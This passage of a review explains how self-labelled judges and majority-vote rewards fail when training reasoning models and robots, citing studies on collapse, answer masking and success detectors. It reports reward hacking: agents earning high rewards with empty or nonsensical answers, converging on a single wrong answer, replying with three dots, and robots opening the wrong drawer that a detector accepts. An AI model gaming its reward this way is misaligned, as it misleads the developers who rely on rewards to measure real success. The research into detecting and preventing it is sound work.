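The third step is the most plausible. Training rewards the judge for choosing positions with a high score, which is the logarithm of this product. The method scores about 13 solutions in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones.

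Here too, the judge's self-generated training signal could reinforce itself. The joint score became spuriously high when the judge gave every solution the same verdict, either "wrong from the first step" or "no error". The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than roughly three quarters of a batch receive one of these two verdicts. They also rewarded the judge for keeping some uncertainty. When that reward was too weak, the judge became almost certain of every verdict within 400 steps. These runs reached the highest joint scores, so a developer selecting by that score alone would have chosen a collapsed judge.

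With the safeguards, the unsupervised judge found first errors more reliably than the language model it came from. On the hardest of four test sets, it scored 39.8 on F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, compared with 26.6 for the original model. It was also as good as the judge with human labels at choosing the best of eight solutions. Its choices were right 60.1% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for the supervised judge.

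Gadetsky and colleagues then used each judge as the only reward for agents in training runs of 532 iterations.

| Agent | Judge with human step labels | Judge with model-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 iterations | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed at about 30 | Collapsed at about 100 |

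The Qwen2.5-7B agent also collapsed differently under the two judges. With the supervised judge, it ended up producing empty or nonsensical answers that still earned high rewards, while with the unsupervised judge it wrote one sensible step and stopped. The smaller mathematics model ended up about four points more accurate on average with the unsupervised judge than with a reward for correct final answers.

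Model-made labels are therefore not always worse for the agent than human ones. The experiment doesn't show that they are better, since the judges also differed in how they learned. The supervised judge fitted its labels directly, while the other used reinforcement learning with a reward for uncertainty, which may have made it harder to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues leave the cause open. Neither judge changed while the agents trained, so these collapses reflect exploitation rather than confirmation bias.

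The comparison reveals a limit of static tests. Two judges that were equally good at choosing among eight ordinary solutions behaved very differently once an agent trained against them, because training led the agent to kinds of answers not found among ordinary solutions. Accuracy on held-out human data has the same weakness. It can show that a judge is too poor to use, and it can reveal a bias such as PairRM's if the test reports the relevant category separately. But it doesn't measure how a judge scores an unusual output, such as an empty page, unless the test includes one.

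## Experiments in which the agent's own majority vote is the reward

Gadetsky and colleagues kept their judges fixed while agents trained against them. At the opposite extreme, there is no separate judge, and training rewards rollouts for matching the agent's own majority vote. Every update to the agent also changes the next vote, so voting is the limiting case of the loop, in which the judge retrains at every step only on its own labels. It is also the easiest case to measure, because researchers mostly use mathematics problems with known answers, which they hide during training and later compare with the majority-vote labels.

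### One problem and eight answers

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a vote-trained agent's rollout on a problem that asks for a + b, where x = a and x = b are the vertical asymptotes of y = (5x² − 9)/(3x² + 5x + 2). The agent derives the right answer, −5/3, without a mistake, then gives 1 as its final answer.

Suppose eight rollouts on this problem end in 1 four times, in −5/3 three times and in 5/3 once. (The counts are invented.) The majority-vote label is 1, so four wrong rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, which set the direction and size of the update:

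advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

The rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the four rollouts that gave the wrong majority answer get an advantage of +1, and training makes them more likely. The other four, including all three right ones, get −1 and become less likely. With the true label, the right rollouts would have had an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77.

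The update makes the agent more likely to answer 1, so 1 is more likely to win the next vote. In the plug example, a developer could have updated the agent without retraining the detector, but here a single update changes both the agent and the vote that rewards it. Training on this problem stops if all eight rollouts agree, even on a wrong answer.

### Early gains and sudden collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem. They trained it separately on three collections: 12,000 problems from MATH, 17,398 mostly harder ones from DAPO, and 919 from past rounds of AIME, an American competition. They then tested the agents on other competition problems.

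At its best, voting roughly doubled the agent's accuracy with each collection. With MATH and AIME it matched training on the true answers, and with DAPO it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of such training. These gains are possible because the most common of 32 answers, which serves as the label, is right more often than a single answer. The labels can also improve with training. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the agent on unlabelled test problems, the majority answer among 32 rollouts became somewhat more accurate than the starting model's majority answer.

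On DAPO, accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then collapsed, just as the reward and the agent's divergence from the starting model jumped. After 1,200 steps, the agent responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. On MATH, a similar collapse occurred after more than two passes through the data.

On DAPO, the agent's accuracy peaked after it had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 problems, at 16 per step, which is about half of the collection. The decline therefore began before the agent had seen any problem twice, so the agent cannot have got worse by memorising wrong labels for particular problems, as an image classifier might. Training must have changed how it answers problems in general.

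### How one answer spread to every problem

Ye and colleagues documented the clearest case of such a collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts each. During training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The maximum reward appears to be 2, because a readable final answer earns an extra point. In the last 50 steps, nearly every rollout gave 1 as its final answer, which is correct for about 2.4% of the problems.

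By then almost 98% of the majority-vote labels were wrong, while the reward was close to perfect. The errors were consistent, whereas random mistakes would have produced a spread of different answers, so Ye and colleagues attribute them to a bias in the agent rather than to chance variation in the votes.

They explain the spread with a simplified model of the network's last layer. On problem x, each possible answer k has the score

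score = w_k · h(x) + b_k,

where h(x) is the network's internal representation at the point where it writes the answer. The weights w_k and b_k are the same for all problems. When k wins a vote, the update raises b_k, which makes k more probable on every problem. Suppose the answer 1 has a probability of 5% on some unrelated problem. If its b_k rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the probability becomes 12.5%. If b_k rises by 3, the probability becomes 51%, and 1 now tends to win the vote there as well, which raises b_k again.

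Ye and colleagues prove that an agent which gives the same answer to every problem is in a stable state, because all rewards are equal and the updates stop. Updates also stop if the agent settles on a different answer for each problem, so training can end without a universal answer, and may do so when the collection of problems is small. When Shafayat and colleagues trained an agent on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its repeated attempts at a problem came to agree in nearly every case, and its accuracy remained high. They suggest that the agent reached agreement on these few problems before it could learn to give the same answer to everything, whereas a large collection keeps supplying problems on which its answers still disagree.

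### Right answers that disappear

Settling on one answer per problem has a drawback that average accuracy does not show. Ye and colleagues also trained three agents directly on unlabelled test problems from five mathematics benchmarks. They measured average accuracy and coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 4, 8 or 16 attempts, depending on the benchmark. The table gives accuracy followed by coverage, each averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column shows results for their proposed remedy, which keeps the vote but masks part of the update.

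| Agent | Before training | Voting | Voting with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3% / 49.6% | 38.0% / 47.3% | 41.5% / 52.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% / 46.3% | 33.2% / 37.0% | 34.2% / 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 56.8% | 46.9% / 52.2% | 46.8% / 55.2% |

Using the majority vote as the reward raised accuracy and lowered coverage for all three agents. Llama's accuracy rose by almost six points, but its coverage fell enough to lower the average of the two from 36.9 to 35.1. Ye and colleagues interpret the lower average as convergence on wrong answers, although the whole decline came from coverage.

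Llama's results on AIME 2024 show the extreme case. Before training, it solved 7 of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training on its own majority vote, it solved only two, but it solved those two in all 16 attempts. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%. On at least five problems that it had sometimes solved before, none of its 16 attempts now contained the right answer, so a vote among them could not select it.

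*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with either majority-vote labels or true answers, and tested it on six benchmarks. Majority-vote labels raised average accuracy from 25.7% to 33.0%, but coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, fell from 54.8% to 47.1%. True answers raised accuracy to 38.9% and left coverage almost unchanged at 55.5%. Wrong labels, rather than reinforcement learning alone, therefore seem to have caused the narrowing in this setting, probably because voting penalises a right answer whenever it is in the minority.

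### Freezing the votes

Shafayat and colleagues also tested fixed labels. They had the starting model vote once on every problem and used the winning answers as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable than with labels from the agent's current votes and reached a similar accuracy.

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of retraining the judge, because both runs started from the same model's votes and only one kept updating them. The stored labels kept all the starting model's wrong majorities, yet the agent trained on them did about as well as the agent trained on live votes did at its peak. Similarly, in ConsistRM, labels fixed in the first round produced a better judge than labels that followed the judge's latest verdicts.

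Stored labels also remove the reward for collapsing to the same answer on every problem. An agent that always answers 1 is rewarded only where the stored label is 1, perhaps a few problems in a hundred, but under live voting it earns the full reward on every problem. Live voting rewards any answer that the agent gives consistently, while a wrong stored label rewards only one particular mistake on one problem.

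### Noise, coupling and over-reward

Tan and colleagues propose three measures of what goes wrong in such training. The problem with the asymptotes can illustrate all of them.

The noise is the average distance between the reward a rollout gets and the reward it should get. Of the eight rollouts, four give the wrong answer 1 and get a reward of 1 instead of 0, three give the right answer −5/3 and get 0 instead of 1, and one gives the wrong answer 5/3 and correctly gets 0. The noise is therefore 7/8. If each rollout's reward were instead the share of rollouts with the same answer (0.5 for 1, 0.375 for −5/3 and 0.125 for 5/3), the noise would be 0.5. Tan and colleagues prove that this softer reward has less noise whenever the majority is wrong and the right answer is the second most common. When the majority is right, the ordinary vote is better because it has no noise.

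Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the agent's own opinion:

coupling = 1 − average |reward used − reward from the agent's own vote|.

When the agent's vote is the reward, the two terms are identical and the coupling is always 1.

The third measure compares two kinds of error. Under-reward is the amount by which right rollouts get too little, and over-reward is the amount by which wrong ones get too much. The measure is

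(under-reward ÷ over-reward) − (share of right rollouts ÷ share of wrong rollouts).

The second ratio is the value expected if errors affected right and wrong rollouts equally often. A negative result indicates a lean towards over-reward. For the asymptotes problem alone, the result is 3/4 − 3/5, or +0.15, which suggests a lean towards under-reward. Under the ordinary vote, a wrong majority on a single problem can never produce a negative value, but pooling problems can. Suppose the agent also answers an easier problem correctly eight times out of eight. Together, the two problems have 11 right rollouts and 5 wrong ones, and the result is 3/4 − 11/5 = −1.45. The vote makes no errors on the easy problem, so all its errors are on the problem the agent mostly gets wrong. As the agent converges on a wrong answer to a problem, its right rollouts disappear and only over-reward remains.

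To find out which of these faults matter, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. They started with perfect rewards and corrupted them in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same noise level, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. They attribute this to over-reward pushing the agent towards wrong answers, while under-reward only weakens the push towards right ones. Coupling strengthened good updates when the majority was right and bad updates when it was wrong.

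In ordinary self-rewarded training on the same arithmetic problems, noise accumulated and the errors drifted towards over-reward. Both trends are consistent with the proposed mechanism, but the causal evidence comes from rewards corrupted in ways the researchers designed.

### A second agent in the vote

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose training two agents together and having them vote jointly. In their main experiment, each agent contributes eight rollouts per problem, which matches the total for a single agent with 16. Suppose a second agent answers the asymptote problem with −5/3 five times, 5/3 twice and 1 once. Among the 16 rollouts, −5/3 now leads the answer 1 by eight votes to five, so the label is right. The first agent's coupling to its own vote drops from 1 to 1/8.

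Two further changes soften the reward. If s is the share of pooled rollouts with the same answer, the reward is

reward = (1 − α) × s + α × (1 for the majority answer, 0 for any other),

where α rises with the agents' confidence in the majority. The script also uses fewer of the majority's rollouts for training when α is low. The two agents train on different problems, which keeps them diverse, and at the end the researchers merge their weights into one model.

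Average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 33.0% for the ordinary vote, 35.3% for the best existing method without labels and 38.9% for training on true answers. Coverage was 52.8%, above the ordinary vote's 47.1% but below the untrained model's 54.8%. In the ablations, removing the second agent did the most harm.

If both agents make the same mistake, the joint vote supports it. NELL's two extractors had the same weakness with "persistent cookies". Tan and colleagues start both agents from a single model by default, so some shared mistakes seem likely.

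Their own analysis of the selection step indicates how common confident mistakes are. The pooled majority held an average of 12.1 of the 16 rollouts when it was right and 9.9 when it was wrong. The other figures imply that when the majority was wrong, only about 0.5 of the 16 rollouts were right on average. Shifting weight to the minority in those cases would therefore seldom have rewarded a right answer, because there was usually none to reward. The selection rule used almost as many rollouts when the majority was wrong (11.3) as when it was right (12.0), and about half of the selected rollouts still had the wrong reward.

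### More rollouts do not correct a wrong majority

The bounds derived by Wang and colleagues imply that a larger vote only makes a wrong majority more certain. Ye and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 64 rollouts per problem in a version of their method. Average scores over nine benchmarks were 34.4, 34.7 and 34.4, while training time grew from 4.5 to nearly 23 hours. They believe that larger samples strengthen false agreement. The differences in score are too small to show this, but they suggest that chance variation in the votes was not the main obstacle.

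Wang and colleagues designed their training method to address this chance variation. When rollouts disagree on a problem, the method gives more weight to preferences that the agent already satisfies, which makes the updates more cautious. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so some of the damage seems to come from narrow votes.

### Masking the answer

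Ye and colleagues noticed that the collapse was concentrated in the few words of the final answer. Under voting, the probabilities of those words moved rapidly away from the starting model's, while those of the reasoning before them moved much more slowly. Changing the answer is the way to gain agreement with the smallest penalty, since training penalises each changed token and the answer has only a few.

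Their remedy is to mask the answer in the update. The vote still determines each rollout's reward, but the update applies that reward only to the reasoning and formatting tokens, not to the answer tokens. In the asymptote problem, the rollout that derived −5/3 and then wrote 1 would still get a high reward, but training would reinforce its correct derivation and would not directly reinforce the 1.

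The full method also changes the reward to the share of votes for each rollout's answer. To add votes with little compute, the script shows the agent two of its own solutions and asks for a final answer without new reasoning. Eight rollouts can form 56 ordered pairs, so the pool of votes grows from 8 to 64. When exactly one solution in a pair was right, the agent eventually picked the right answer about 90% of the time.

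The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general tasks after training on MATH.

| Agent | Before | Voting | Masked method | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

These figures understate the benefit of masking, because the voting column shows the agents' scores from before they collapsed. For methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint, chosen with a labelled validation set. The masked method stayed stable over ten passes through the data.

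The mask itself seems to prevent the collapse. When the researchers removed it but kept the softer reward and the paired comparisons, the collapse returned. When they let a fraction of the reward reach the answer tokens, a quarter of the usual strength was safe, half led to gradual decline, and three quarters led to rapid collapse.

Ye and colleagues present a proof that masking prevents collapse, but the proof has a gap, so their stable runs are better evidence. The mask covers only the answer inside the final box. An agent could still write "so the answer is 1" just before the box, and the reward would reinforce that sentence. The proof relies on a penalty for changing the reasoning, but the penalty grows with the amount of text changed, so it would be small for one short sentence. The network also uses the same weights for reasoning and answers, so an update to one can change the other.

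Masking also does not change the labels, so when the majority answer to a problem is wrong, training still favours the reasoning that led to it. It does prevent one answer from spreading across unrelated problems, which may be why coverage fell less than under ordinary voting.

### When voting stays stable

Training on easy problems delays the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, and accuracy did not collapse in three passes and reached about the same level as training on all of DAPO with true answers. They could select the easy problems without labels by measuring how often the starting model's rollouts agreed, and the same selection method worked for the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. One reason may be that majority answers to easy problems are mostly right. Another may be that the reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left few disagreements to learn from.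 The researchers caution that longer training could still end in collapse.

A stronger starting model also helps, but not indefinitely. Shafayat and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH. Ye and colleagues trained the same model for ten passes through their MATH problems. With voting, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%. With masking, it peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%.

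*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, under prolonged training, voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics and science problems. The general model Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily in science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on one response. Other models did not benefit. Ye and colleagues obtained gains from voting with general models, but they stopped at the best checkpoint. The two results are compatible if early gains are common but rarely last.

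In the same experiments, several models tolerated a moderate share of wrong labels mixed in with true ones. Replacing all the true labels with self-generated rewards did much more harm. The remaining true labels may explain the difference, because with them an agent that gives the same answer to every problem is still penalised on most problems, however confident it becomes.

Rewards based on the agent's confidence instead of its votes are no safer. In the same study, they led to collapse in every setting. Ye and colleagues tested such a reward on open-ended writing. It favoured responses whose wording the agent was sure of, and the agent soon answered nearly every request with three dots.

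Developers with a few true labels can at least stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the true answers only to monitor accuracy. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on this sample as on the other test sets. The training reward could not have shown them when to stop, because it was highest after the collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several methods that use no labels, such as filtering out uncertain votes or intervening before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, and notes that the reward still depends on the agent's own distribution of answers.

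### Judges that read the answer

A separate judge does not reward agreement itself. A plug detector compares the image with what it has learned about insertions, so repeating one failure everywhere earns reward only if the detector scores that failure as a success. A retrained detector can also keep old labels in its training data, which keep its scores stable while the agent changes. Its coupling to the agent is then below 1, and errors may take longer to build up than in the voting experiments. Masking has no obvious equivalent for the robot, because an image of the socket contains no short answer to separate from the rest.

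But a judge that reads the agent's work has another weakness. Ye and colleagues replaced the vote with three existing process reward models, which scored the agent's reasoning. Accuracy started at about 53% with each one and fell to 2.2% or less within 30 to 40 steps, sooner than voting usually fails. They don't describe retraining these models, so the agent was presumably exploiting fixed judges. Tan and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge written answers, and average accuracy ended at 13.4%, about half that of the untrained agent. On their arithmetic problems, judging had reduced the overall coupling, but coupling could stay high on wrong rollouts, where it is harmful.

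Freezing therefore has different effects in the two settings. New text from the agent cannot change whether a rollout matches a stored answer such as −5/3, but a frozen judge has to score whatever the agent writes next, including text unlike anything in its training data.

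## Success detectors on robots

A success detector on a robot also has to score whatever the agent does next, usually from a few camera images. If a developer let such a detector label its own training data, the loop would start from the mistakes the detector already makes. Three studies from 2026 measured such mistakes in fixed detectors and checks, but did not measure how retraining would change the error rates.

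### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, which receives the instruction and eight frames of an attempt. True labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer opened at least 54 mm. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further.

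The table applies Robometer's usual success threshold of 0.6 to 4,464 attempts from five training runs.

| True outcome | Attempts | Accepted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,009 | 73.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 1,130 | 89.4% |
| Other failure | 1,325 | 1.6% |

If a script had stored these verdicts as training labels, about 2,500 attempts would have entered the training set as successes, although 41% of them had failed. Of the attempts labelled as failures, 27% had succeeded.

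In the plug example, the judge accepted successes more often than lookalikes, so the lookalikes became rarer as long as the judge wasn't retrained. Here, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures higher than successes, so under the same update rule the ratio of these failures to successes would grow by about 22% per update, even without retraining. However, the figures come from agents that had already trained against Robometer, and such training favours the failures that Robometer scores highly. On rollouts from a policy that had never trained against a learned reward, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average and successes 0.64.

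An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. One common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On that untrained policy's rollouts it was 0.850, which looks respectable. Luo and colleagues split it by kind of failure. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, and against them the figure was only 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The other failures were easy to recognise, and because they were so numerous they determined the average:

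0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The researchers also rescored stored videos with a different instruction, "open the top drawer". Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (0.75 on average) than to those that had opened the top one (0.60). Its scores apparently depend on the kind of task but don't reliably reflect which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend training data that show the same action on the wrong object. The agent's own rollouts contain many such cases, but a self-labelling script would wrongly store most of them as successes.

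Training an agent on the scores of Robometer, a frozen success detector, made it open the wrong drawer more often. In simulation, this training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true outcomes instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. On a physical arm, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts before this training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and 10.0% after training on true outcomes. Because success rose with both training signals, a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

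Luo and colleagues could predict the increase in wrong-drawer attempts from the first rollouts. An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace, which is a slightly different form of the update rule in the plug example. Wrong-drawer attempts had an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so under this rule they should become more common. The rule was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training.

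Their fix needs a simulator but no human labels. After each attempt, the script returns the drawers not named in the instruction to their starting positions, renders the frames again and scores the new frames. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. These scores might make better labels for retraining a detector, but Luo and colleagues kept Robometer frozen throughout.

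### Detectors that specialise

Retraining a detector on one robot's rollouts makes it a specialist in that robot's work, but *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) casts doubt on whether specialists judge better. The study tested whether 13 vision-language models, which take both images and text, could tell if a robot had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, which was general-purpose, reached 77%.

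Other researchers had fine-tuned five of the models to detect robot failures. The table compares each with the model it started from.

| Specialist | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| ViFailback-8B | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50.3% | 50.6% |

None of the specialists beat its base model, although Guardian and FailSense came so close that one should call those two a tie.

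Narrow training data could explain the losses, and Guardian's results are the best evidence for this. Guardian beat its base model on the two sources that come from its own developers, but on the eleven others that allow a comparison, it scored 59.6% and its base model 63.9%. A model that had learned the appearance of a few scenes and lost some general ability would likely show this pattern.

RoboFAC's results suggest another explanation. On recordings from its own source, it labeled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. About 80% of the attempts in its published test set are failures, so a model that answers "failure" nearly every time scores about 81% there. If its training data had a similar imbalance, fine-tuning may have mainly trained it to answer "failure" most of the time. The remedy would then be to change the mix of labels, and more varied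 scenes might not help.

Navasardyan and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. One could fine-tune two copies of the same base model on datasets of the same size and balance, one drawn from a single source and the other from many. If only the single-source copy did worse than the base model on unfamiliar sources, narrow scenes would be the cause.

The most worrying result for the plug robot concerns precise assembly, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact. The 13 models averaged 52% on these recordings, and the best reached 60%. A majority vote of the three strongest models reached 55%, since voting helps little when none of the models can detect the evidence of contact.

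The researchers also informally read the written reasoning of one strong model, Gemma-4-31B-it, for a small share of the errors. The reasoning often included a doubt, but the model answered "success" anyway. This reading gives no error rate, but a detector that answers "success" despite such doubts will tend to produce false positives on failures that look like successes. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome helped the best model somewhat. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, and balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%.

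### Failures that pass the robot's own check

Scripted checks, an alternative to learned detectors, can also accept many failures as successes. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot that passes a cube from one gripper to the other or inserts a peg. He shifted and turned the objects slightly, varied their friction and ran a scripted controller. For each task, he kept 500 attempts that had passed the robot's own check, which uses only joint sensors. Of these, 238 (47.6%) were failures in the cube task and 159 (31.8%) in the peg task.

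Bedi chose the disturbances, used a single random seed and worked only in simulation, so these figures don't estimate how often real robots count their own failures as successes. He also acknowledges that a loose check accounts for much of the cube figure. The experiment does show that a simple check can pass many failures even when no learned judge is involved.

A detector trained only on attempts that passed could not learn this, because they are all labeled "success". Bedi therefore trained two more detectors on the simulator's true outcomes, one using joint velocities and one using the position and visible size of the object in the final camera image. In the peg task, the camera detector caught 94% of the false successes and kept 99% of the real ones. Removing the attempts it rejected would cut the share of failures from 32% to about 3%. The joint-velocity detector caught 65% and kept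 81%, which would leave about 17% failures.

Even the joint-velocity result is optimistic, because the differences between success and failure were so small that sensor noise on a real robot would probably hide them. The second check in a peg task therefore has to use direct observations of the peg.

### Positive labels only from people

Zhang and colleagues' EvoHIL system labels a frame 1 only if the operator confirms it, and treats all other frames as provisional negatives. The detector can still give a reward on its own, but only if its probability exceeds 0.95 in two consecutive frames. Any reward ends the attempt.

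Suppose the plug on the rim scores 0.97 in two frames and the operator does nothing. The robot gets its reward, but the next retraining treats both frames as failures and lowers their score. False positives in this system therefore become training data that correct the error, if the network can distinguish the rim from the socket.

When the detector is corrected, Zhang and colleagues never rewrite the rewards already in the agent's memory. The agent therefore learns its value estimates from a stable history, but it also keeps training on the mistaken rewards after the detector has stopped making the mistake.

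Each retraining has four steps.

1. The script draws confirmed frames, varies them with random crops and colour changes, and adds five provisional negatives for each positive.
2. It trains a candidate detector on these labels, with a small penalty for departing from the scores of the original detector.
3. It tests the candidate on a quarter of the labelled frames, which it has held out. It discards the candidate unless balanced accuracy exceeds 0.92.
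4. If the candidate passes, each weight of the detector in use becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the candidate's.

The last step makes the detector change slowly. If successive candidates were all alike, seven would have to pass before they made up more than half of the detector in use. This limits the damage from one bad candidate, but it also limits how much one good candidate can help after a sudden change in lighting.

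The test in step 3 uses the same labels as training. If the operator mistakes a plug resting on the rim for an insertion, a candidate that repeats the mistake scores higher. The 0.92 threshold therefore protects against unstable training and poor generalisation, but not against the operator's systematic errors.

### The opposite bias

The drawback of this rule is that it labels unconfirmed successes as negatives. Such data are called positive-unlabelled, because the positives are trustworthy, if every confirmation is right, and the rest is a mixture of successes and failures. In the relation given earlier, the probability of a confirmation is the probability of success times q, the operator's chance of confirming a success. If q varies between images, it can upset their ranking. Suppose that operators confirm 60% of successes under a bright lamp and 20% under a dim one. A certain success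 under the dim lamp then has a 20% chance of being confirmed, while an image under the bright lamp with only a 50% chance of being a success has a 30% chance. A detector that fitted these labels perfectly would rank the uncertain image above the certain success.

The 5-to-1 sampling softens the bias, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much is left. Assume that all seated plugs look alike, that the loss gives positives and negatives equal total weight, and that the detector fits its labels exactly. If a share u of the provisional negatives shows a seated plug, then

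score for a seated plug = 1/(1 + u).

This score exceeds 0.95 only while u is below 5.3%. The robot records ten frames per second, so if the operator confirms success one second after the insertion, about ten frames that show a seated plug are labelled 0. In a 100-frame attempt, u is then about 10% and the score is 0.91, so the detector would never fire on its own. With a half-second delay, the score is just above 0.95.

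If the detector fires first, it leaves only two such frames. In an attempt of 100 frames, the score stays at 0.98. But the trained robot in the paper completes a USB insertion in about 2.5 seconds, or 25 frames, so two frames are 8% of the attempt and the score would fall to 0.93. The detector would stop firing, the operator would have to confirm successes again, and the new positives would dilute the mislabelled frames. Real images vary more than this, and older labels remain in the data, so the exact numbers mean little. This feedback is self-limiting because it counteracts the detector's own decisions, whereas confirmation bias would reinforce them.

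Zhang and colleagues accept this bias because they consider false positives more harmful. A false positive ends the attempt and rewards the robot for a failure. After a false negative, the robot can usually continue until the operator confirms success, so the error mainly takes up human time. If nobody is watching, however, the robot can complete the task and receive no reward.

### Agreement after the lighting changed

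The researchers tested the detector on a low-cost arm that learned to push candy and to stow a medicine box, and changed the scene twice during each training run. After each change, the retrained detector's agreement with the operator's confirmations dropped and then recovered. At the end of the candy run, agreement was about 96%, compared with about 46% for the original detector, which was not retrained. For the medicine box, the figures were about 91% and 40%. Agreement recovered more slowly in that run, and fell to about 65% after one change.

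These figures are balanced accuracy against the operator's confirmations rather than true success, and each comes from a single training run. A detector that correctly recognises a success the operator missed is scored as wrong. The test frames come from the same growing collection that supplies the training data, which favours the retrained detector.

Still, missed confirmations can hardly explain a score of 46%. Most unconfirmed frames come from the middle of an attempt, before the candy has arrived, and a working detector would reject those. The original detector evidently stopped being useful when the scene changed. Its training data was too narrow and did not include images under the new lighting. The operator's confirmations supplied the missing images and their labels.

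The robot's success rate gives separate evidence on whether the retrained detector helped. Under changed lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93% of attempts at pushing candy and 73% at stowing the box, compared with 70% and 47% without the retrained detector. Each version was one selected policy from one training run, and the versions with parts removed had only 30 test attempts per task. The differences are large enough to be encouraging, but a second training run might well have changed them.

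None of the ablations retrains the detector on positives it labelled itself, so they don't test the danger that the labelling rule is meant to prevent. The ablation that removes the retrained detector measures only what is lost without human-guided retraining.

### Every rollout as a negative

Where no operator is present, a developer could go further and label every image from the robot as a negative, taking positives only from a fixed set of human examples. The formula above still applies, and if the script compares only final images, u is the robot's success rate. The detector's score for a real success then falls as the robot improves, from 0.91 when the robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts to 0.67 at 50% and 0.5 at 100%, where the score favors neither success nor failure.

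Lookalike failures would still get low scores, provided that the human examples include none of them and the network can distinguish them from successes. The scores may therefore still rank successes above failures even when a fixed threshold no longer works. With a threshold of 0.95, successes would stop earning reward once more than about one attempt in twenty succeeded.

Positive-unlabelled learning offers a correction. If a share π of the robot's attempts are successes, and they look like the human examples, then

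(1 − π) × loss on failures = loss on all attempts − π × loss on human examples,

where each loss is the average cost of labelling those images as failures. The right-hand side needs no labels for the robot's attempts, and minimising it together with the usual loss on the positives removes the bias. It does require π, which is the very number the detector is supposed to measure and which changes with every update of the agent. It also assumes that the robot succeeds in the ways the examples show. If the robot learns to insert the plug from the other side, the correction treats those successes as failures. Zhang and colleagues refer to Xu and Denil's *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2021) for this way of describing the data, but they make no such subtraction and train on unconfirmed frames as plain negatives.

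### Correcting mistakes by hand, or leaving the detector alone

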